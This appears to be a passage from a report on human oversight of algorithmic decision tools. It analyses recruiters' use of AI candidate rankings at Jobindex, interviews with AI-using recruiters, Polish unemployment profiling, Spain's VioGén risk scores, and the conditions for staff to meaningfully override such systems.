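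That conclusion depends on comparing jobs where recruiters used the list with jobs where they skipped it. The difference is 0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but that is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.) Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. If they tended to skip the list for plumbers and electricians, those jobs would have produced more male candidates whatever the recruiters did.

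The AI's own lists offer a way to check this, because the software produced one for every job, including those where recruiters ignored it. Across the full lists of 100, the parity ratio was 0.642 for all jobs and 0.659 for jobs where recruiters used the list. Since those jobs made up 63 percent of the total, the ratio for skipped jobs must have been roughly

(0.642 − 0.63 × 0.659) / 0.37 ≈ 0.613.

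The AI's lists were about 0.046 more balanced in the jobs where recruiters used them, before any recruiter had chosen anyone. That is slightly more than the 0.041 difference in whom the recruiters contacted. Based on this rough calculation from averages, the choice of jobs could explain the whole apparent benefit of combining people with AI.

A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing, because differences between jobs can't explain the result. Where recruiters used the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted from that list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters' departures from the AI's ranking therefore brought in relatively more women.

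It isn't clear why they did so. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters may not have been trying to balance their lists, although a full CV can contain clues. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helped, because the ratio for recommended candidates rose from 0.650 among those the recruiters saw to 0.743 among those they clicked on and 0.791 among those they contacted. But recruiters might have valued experience that the AI weighted differently, and the AI may have learned preferences from a time when recruiters could see names and photos.

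This looks more encouraging than the laboratory studies in which people followed biased shortlists. One possible reason is that Jobindex recruiters could easily look elsewhere. The ratios even allow a guess at how much they did. If a share *s* of the people they contacted came from the AI's list, and the rest from their own searches, then

0.791*s* + 0.876(1 − *s*) ≈ 0.854, so *s* ≈ 0.26.

So even when recruiters used the list, they seem to have found about three-quarters of their candidates through their own searches, though some of those candidates may also have been on the list. Still, consulting a list but finding most candidates through other searches is very different from using a score to reject everyone below 65.

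The ratio is an imperfect measure of fairness because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. If most vacancies are in trades with few women, it will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat every qualified person alike. For a fairer comparison, Kaya and Bogers also compared contacted candidates with the available CVs in each of 87 job categories. Women were over-represented among those contacted in only 13 categories. In childcare, women had 64 percent of the CVs, but a woman was only 0.73 times as likely as a man to be contacted. In executive management, where men had 75 percent of the CVs, a woman was 1.39 times as likely. Differences between occupations therefore don't account for all of men's advantage, but these figures don't separate jobs where recruiters used the AI from jobs where they didn't.

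Kaya and Bogers also found that the ratios improved over time in the jobs where recruiters used the list. The only explanation they could offer was that recruiters had learned the tool's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's own recommendations for those jobs also became more balanced, even though nobody retrained the software during the study. A change in the CVs, the vacancies, or the jobs for which recruiters used the list could have caused both trends.

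Individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in gender balance between jobs. A ratio based on about 23 people varies a lot by chance, so even real differences between recruiters would explain only a small part of that variation. The low figure therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the bail study, in which some judges were much better than others. That study also measured the quality of judges' decisions, which a gender ratio doesn't measure.

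Jobindex's records contain little evidence about that kind of quality. The company knows how candidates responded, but not whom employers eventually hired. Of the candidates contacted, 71 percent didn't respond, about 15 percent replied positively and 14 percent replied negatively. Jobs with a more balanced list had a very slightly higher share of positive replies, but balance explained less than half a percent of the variation. This is some reassurance that contacting more women didn't mean contacting people who weren't interested. But a candidate can be interested in a job and unsuited to it, so nobody can tell whether the recruiters were right to pass over the AI's top picks.

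The records show even less about honesty. A recruiter may skip the list because the AI is poor at finding electricians, because they dislike the tool, or because they have a friend in mind, and the log would look the same in each case. Jobindex recruiters also did not help write the recommendations, though the software was trained partly on candidates' responses to the recruiters' earlier choices. Only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data of the two, which is another reason to want the same analysis from another company.

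### Recruiters who felt in charge

Jobindex's records show what recruiters did but not how they saw their own role. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring, most of them recruiters or recruitment managers. The interviews, held between September and December 2025, took about an hour each and covered participants' most recent hiring decisions and their general views.

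Nearly everyone felt in control and described AI as a filter or a helpful tip. One director of recruitment said that his team didn't use it to make "any, like, real decisions in hiring". But he also said that software transcribed his team's conversation with the hiring manager, picked out the themes, and used them to write the interview questions and the *rubrics*, the guides to what counts as a good answer. His team made few changes to the results before using them. Another director described AI that found patterns in earlier conversations, built an ideal profile from them, and then drafted the job description and the interview plan.

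Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" in these processes because it shapes what recruiters look for before they assess anyone. It also affected what information people looked at afterwards. One recruiter gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people rarely went back to the transcripts. Another didn't think she needed to double-check the applicants her AI system had filtered out.

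These people had the control that co-author designs are meant to provide. They could write the criteria themselves or rewrite the ones the software gave them. Their accounts suggest that several did neither, yet still felt that the decisions were theirs.

One senior recruiter's account fits especially poorly with the theory that ownership leads to checking. An AI agent screened her applicants, and she said she could "almost blindly" move the 15 percent it approved to the next interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot would do only what she told it to. Having given the agent its instructions seems to have been a reason not to check its choices. She is only one person, though, and she may have been right to trust the agent.

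The interviews don't show how much the AI changed anyone's decisions. Surati and colleagues had no versions of the same rubrics written by recruiters alone, and couldn't see whether different people would have got the jobs. A rubric that software drafts from a conversation with the hiring manager may mostly contain the manager's own ideas, and may even be better than what a busy recruiter would have written. But in a co-author design, the recruiter who adopted the rubric can't easily tell which requirements came from the manager and which the software added, so a bad requirement is harder to recognise when the scores start to go wrong.

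Many of those interviewed had not freely chosen to use AI. One said that her company's goals for the next year included using AI to be more productive, and that everyone had to look for ways to use it more. Almog's freelancers rejected good advice because they didn't want to seem dependent on AI, but recruiters who are told to use it more may accept advice they doubt for fear of seeming resistant.

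Several recruiters in the interviews had also become suspicious of CVs that matched the job description perfectly, because applicants now use AI to tailor them. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Some said they relied more on gut instinct, or on whether someone would fit the company's culture, because they no longer trusted what applicants wrote. A recruiter might therefore reject someone because the score is high, a reason that few official forms are likely to mention. If the form has a box for the criterion the applicant failed to meet, the recruiter will have to leave it empty or invent something, because the applicant didn't fail any.

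AI could also correct a recruiter's reluctance. One chief executive did not want to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on a take-home assessment. An override log would not include this case because her final decision agreed with the AI, yet it is one of the few in which someone openly described how a recommendation changed a decision.

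The sample was small and far from random. Surati and colleagues recruited 19 interviewees by messaging 560 people and found the other three through personal contacts and referrals. Everyone had used generative AI in a recent job, so the sample excludes recruiters who had refused to use it. Three people withheld details of their work because of company policy. Others may have played down their reliance on AI because they thought they shouldn't rely on it. If so, the gap between how much control recruiters feel they have and how much they exercise is probably wider than the interviews suggest.

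### The override records that employers don't publish

None of these sources publishes an override log, so outsiders can't use them to find out how often recruiters at a particular company disagree with its AI or what reasons they give. The ICO names no employers or tools, and it looked at how employers organised hiring, not at what happened to applicants. New York's law makes employers publish impact ratios. Kaya and Bogers published averages from Jobindex's records, but not the records.

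Companies have understandable reasons for this. A full log would contain personal information about applicants, and lawyers could use it against the employer in a discrimination case. But a short table could reveal a great deal without identifying anyone. In the earlier example, the tool recommended interviews for 200 of the 1,000 applicants. The employer might publish this:

| The tool recommended | Applicants | Applications a person opened | Overrides |
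|---|---|---|---|
| An interview | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Rejection | 800 | 40 | 4 |

Recruiters overrode 24 of the 1,000 recommendations, so they agreed with the tool 97.6 percent of the time. That rate is weak evidence of confidence in the tool, because recruiters hardly ever opened an application that it recommended rejecting (third column). Among the applications they opened, they overrode 10 percent of the recommendations in both groups. If the 40 recommended rejections they opened were typical, reading the other 760 would have led to another 76 overrides. Four overrides are too few for a precise estimate, and recruiters may have opened those 40 because something about them looked promising, but the employer would still have reason to check the unopened applications next.

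If recruiters co-author the scores, the table would need another column for applicants whose recommendation changed because someone edited a rating or a weight. Without it, the table would omit overrides disguised as edits.

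## What do audits of similar systems in public services show?

Public bodies have disclosed some of what employers keep private, including how often staff departed from a tool's results and what working conditions were like. They didn't always do so willingly. Poland's labour ministry released the formula it used to sort unemployed people only after the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon won a court case in 2016. None of these tools scored job applicants, but they also produced a result about a person that an employee could accept or change.

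### Polish advisers who almost never disagreed

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job offices put each unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. People in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile I mainly got help finding vacancies, and people in profile III had no access to most programmes. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, software gave 0 to 8 points to each of 24 pieces of information and used the total to choose a profile. Some of the information came from the person's registration, and an adviser supplied the rest by interviewing the person and picking from preset answers.

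Advisers had to enter a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports ministry figures showing that advisers accepted 99.4 percent of profiles in the first six months. In that period, 51.7 percent of advisers never changed a profile, and in 32 percent of offices nobody did. Changes probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4 percent.

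Agreement was high even though the tool was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the formula used unreliable data and misapplied a statistical model from psychology. The ministry had also decided in advance that it wanted about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others, and it adjusted the formula until it gave roughly that result.

An override rate can't show how many errors staff caught, but it does set a limit:

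share of errors corrected ≤ share of results changed / share of results that were wrong.

Advisers changed 0.6 percent of the Polish profiles in those first months. If only 5 percent of the profiles were wrong, advisers corrected at most 12 percent of the errors (0.6/5).

Many offices didn't find the tool useful either. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020), a study of why profiling failed, reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job offices in which 44.6 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better. Some of the discontent was about the rules rather than the formula, since 87.8 percent objected to the range of help each profile allowed. An adviser might agree that someone belonged in profile III but still want to change the profile so that the person could take a course. Similarly, a recruiter who thinks a score is fair but the cut-off is too high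 may be tempted to record that the score was wrong.

### Letting a wrong result stand

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen adviser in each of 190 offices. They asked what the advisers did when a profile seemed wrong, which is close to asking how often advisers spoke up about errors they had noticed.

| How often the adviser changed a profile that seemed wrong | Share of advisers |
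|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of advisers said they usually or always accepted results they thought were wrong. The true share may be higher, since this is unflattering to admit.

The answers are hard to square with how few profiles advisers changed. If "mostly" means 75 percent of the time and "mostly not" means 25 percent, the average adviser changed

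0.18 × 100% + 0.40 × 75% + 0.09 × 50% + 0.24 × 25% ≈ 59%

of the profiles that seemed wrong. Since advisers changed fewer than 4 percent of all profiles, they can have thought only about 0.04/0.59, or 7 percent, were wrong. That is surprisingly few for such a poor tool. Perhaps they didn't notice the errors, or exaggerated how often they corrected them. They may also have dealt with some errors without an official change.

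*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. HIIG's article describes some advisers who treated the computer's result as final, others who used it as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

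The interview gave advisers an easy way to do this. For example, the questionnaire allowed only one main reason for registering at the job office. Flaszyńska reports that 41 percent of people who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance. If someone wanted both insurance and a job, the adviser had to decide which to enter. In most of the offices it inspected, Poland's state auditor found doubts about how to interpret the suggested answers. With questions this vague, a manager would struggle to tell an honest interpretation from a convenient one. The unemployed person couldn't easily check the adviser's interpretation either, because the ministry advised staff to hide the questionnaire, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's earlier *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

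### What it cost an adviser to object

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief on why human oversight fails. The brief describes advisers with too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

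Advisers had little to gain financially from moving someone who was hard to place out of profile III. Flaszyńska explains that staff earned bonuses when their office got many people into work, and that low pay made these bonuses feel like an extra month's salary. The bonuses led staff to focus more on people who were easy to place.

The ministry collected the reasons for overrides and wrote a report about them in 2014, but that doesn't mean anyone checked the reasons against people's real circumstances. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska discuss electronic surveillance as one of the influences on advisers. If staff think the record exists to monitor them, asking for reasons may simply lead them to override less often.

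Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected their work setting. In Poland, policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected what staff did, so training on automation bias would have done little to help an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

A few Polish staff co-authored the scoring tool. People from eight job offices joined the ministry's team, helped write the questions and argued over how many points each answer should get. Researchers could check whether those offices later changed profiles more often than the rest or entered answers differently, but nobody seems to have done this. The comparison would be only suggestive, because the ministry chose the offices. After abolishing profiling, the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and revised it using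 proposals from 129 offices, but left the scoring formula alone.

### Police who followed the score 95 percent of the time

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be harmed again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software turns the answers into a risk level. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. The EDPS reports that an external audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. A New York Times article copied in the AI Incident Database attributes the same figure to officials, so the two reports may not be independent.

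According to the same article, about 14 percent of women whom the algorithm rated as low risk reported being harmed again, or about 140 of every 1,000. If officers changed 5 percent of these 1,000 ratings and chose perfectly, they would raise the ratings of 50 of those 140 women. Nobody could choose that well, and not all 140 ratings were mistakes, since a low rating doesn't promise safety. But officers who change so few ratings can't make up for much of what the software misses.

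The article also reports a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. That figure may overstate how often the ratings were wrong, because high ratings can lead to protection that prevents a killing, which leaves a larger share of the deaths among women with low ratings. It also doesn't show how many of the 55 ratings an officer had doubted.

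Officers might leave a score alone for several reasons. They can raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thinks one is too high has to accept it. Raising a rating uses up protection that other women need. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that there were about 61,000 active cases in January 2020, that few police had training in gender-based violence, and that some relied blindly on the software.

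Some victims' organisations disagreed about what was wrong. They think a low rating makes no sense for anyone who has gone to the police, because abusers treat the report as a challenge. If they are right, the mistake affects every case, and overriding one rating doesn't correct the formula. This is a good argument for giving staff some way to change the criteria.

But the Basque Country's own tool shows a risk of letting staff contribute. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, it leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions. The tool was originally for police, but judges later began using it too. The EDPS reports that both groups often lacked the training to interpret its results. A judge could therefore mistake an officer's opinion for independent evidence. The same could happen when a recruiter's rating enters an AI score and a hiring manager sees only the total.

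### Where staff disagreed more often

Staff elsewhere have overridden tools far more often, including the American bail judges and the child-welfare hotline staff discussed earlier.

| Tool | Did staff supply the answers it scored? | How often staff departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling, first six months | Yes, most of them | 0.6% of profiles |
| VioGén | Yes | About 5% of recommendations |
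| Bail algorithm | No | 18% of recommendations |
| Child-welfare hotline | No | 34% of flagged cases |

The hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a flag, so having to ask permission doesn't always stop people from disagreeing.

Staff who supplied the answers overrode the tools least. Both sides of the argument about co-authoring would expect this, since the answers may already reflect what staff know or may hide their disagreement. But four tools are very weak evidence, especially since judges have much more independence than job advisers and the hotline figure covers only flagged cases. Even so, employers should be cautious about treating a low override rate as a sign of satisfaction if recruiters can enter their own ratings.

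Interview evidence is more encouraging. Snow interviewed frontline public staff for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgment. Ignoring the algorithm was less common, and simply deferring to it was rare. But these are the staff's own accounts of their decisions, and someone can think hard about every case and still agree with the algorithm 95 percent of the time.

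### What real authority requires

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Staff need a way to change the result, enough information to judge it, the freedom to change it, and intentions that fit the job. Polish advisers could change the result, but those whose managers banned changes were not free to do so. The EDPS stresses that staff must be able to override a system without fearing consequences from their employer.

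From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but this check failed because of the reviewers' intentions. They understood the system and in theory had the power to stop it, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without a proper check.

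Consulting people about a tool can also give them no real influence over it. When the UK's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Even so, the EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected people to help design such systems, including hiring systems, and expects this to make the people overseeing the systems more motivated and accountable. This is very close to the argument for co-authoring. But its example here, Robodebt, shows that bad targets can corrupt oversight, not that a role in the design would have prevented it.

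Its practical suggestions are easier to test. One is to have two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, unlike the Swiss credit officers, who checked ratings a colleague had already entered. Another comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could plant errors in the same way, like those in the trial proposed earlier, though a recruiter who suspects a test has little to lose by objecting.

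A follow-up checklist from the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights, and lighter checks for other systems.

### How far recruiters resemble advisers and police

The pressures in the Polish job offices could easily arise in a company. If a recruiter must write a justification to override a score but can accept it with one click, accepting will be the easier choice on a busy day. Managers can also discourage overrides, for instance by questioning every one. Recruiters whose bosses reward them for filling jobs quickly may behave like Robodebt staff who had to meet a volume target.

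Commercial incentives could make recruiters even less likely to correct a low score. A job office is supposed to help every unemployed person who registers, so it fails at its basic task each time a profile is wrong. An employer with one vacancy needs only one good person. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 applicants but still shortlists someone excellent, the company may lose almost nothing.

The volume of work differs too. A Polish adviser interviewed each person, and Spanish police deal with women who have come to them for help. The 99.4 percent agreement in Poland therefore concerned people an adviser had interviewed, whereas a similar figure from an employer could include hundreds of unopened applications. Advisers and police also learned things from the person directly, which a recruiter usually can't do until the interview.

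Polish jobseekers had no formal way to contest their profiles. But some complained under administrative law, and Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, whose 2018 ruling helped end it. Rejected job applicants may have a legal right to challenge an automated decision, but that right is difficult to use if they don't know software scored them.

Mistakes in hiring are also much easier to miss. Spanish judges could review 98 cases because a killing leaves a record that leads back to the original risk score, but there is no such record when an applicant is wrongly rejected.
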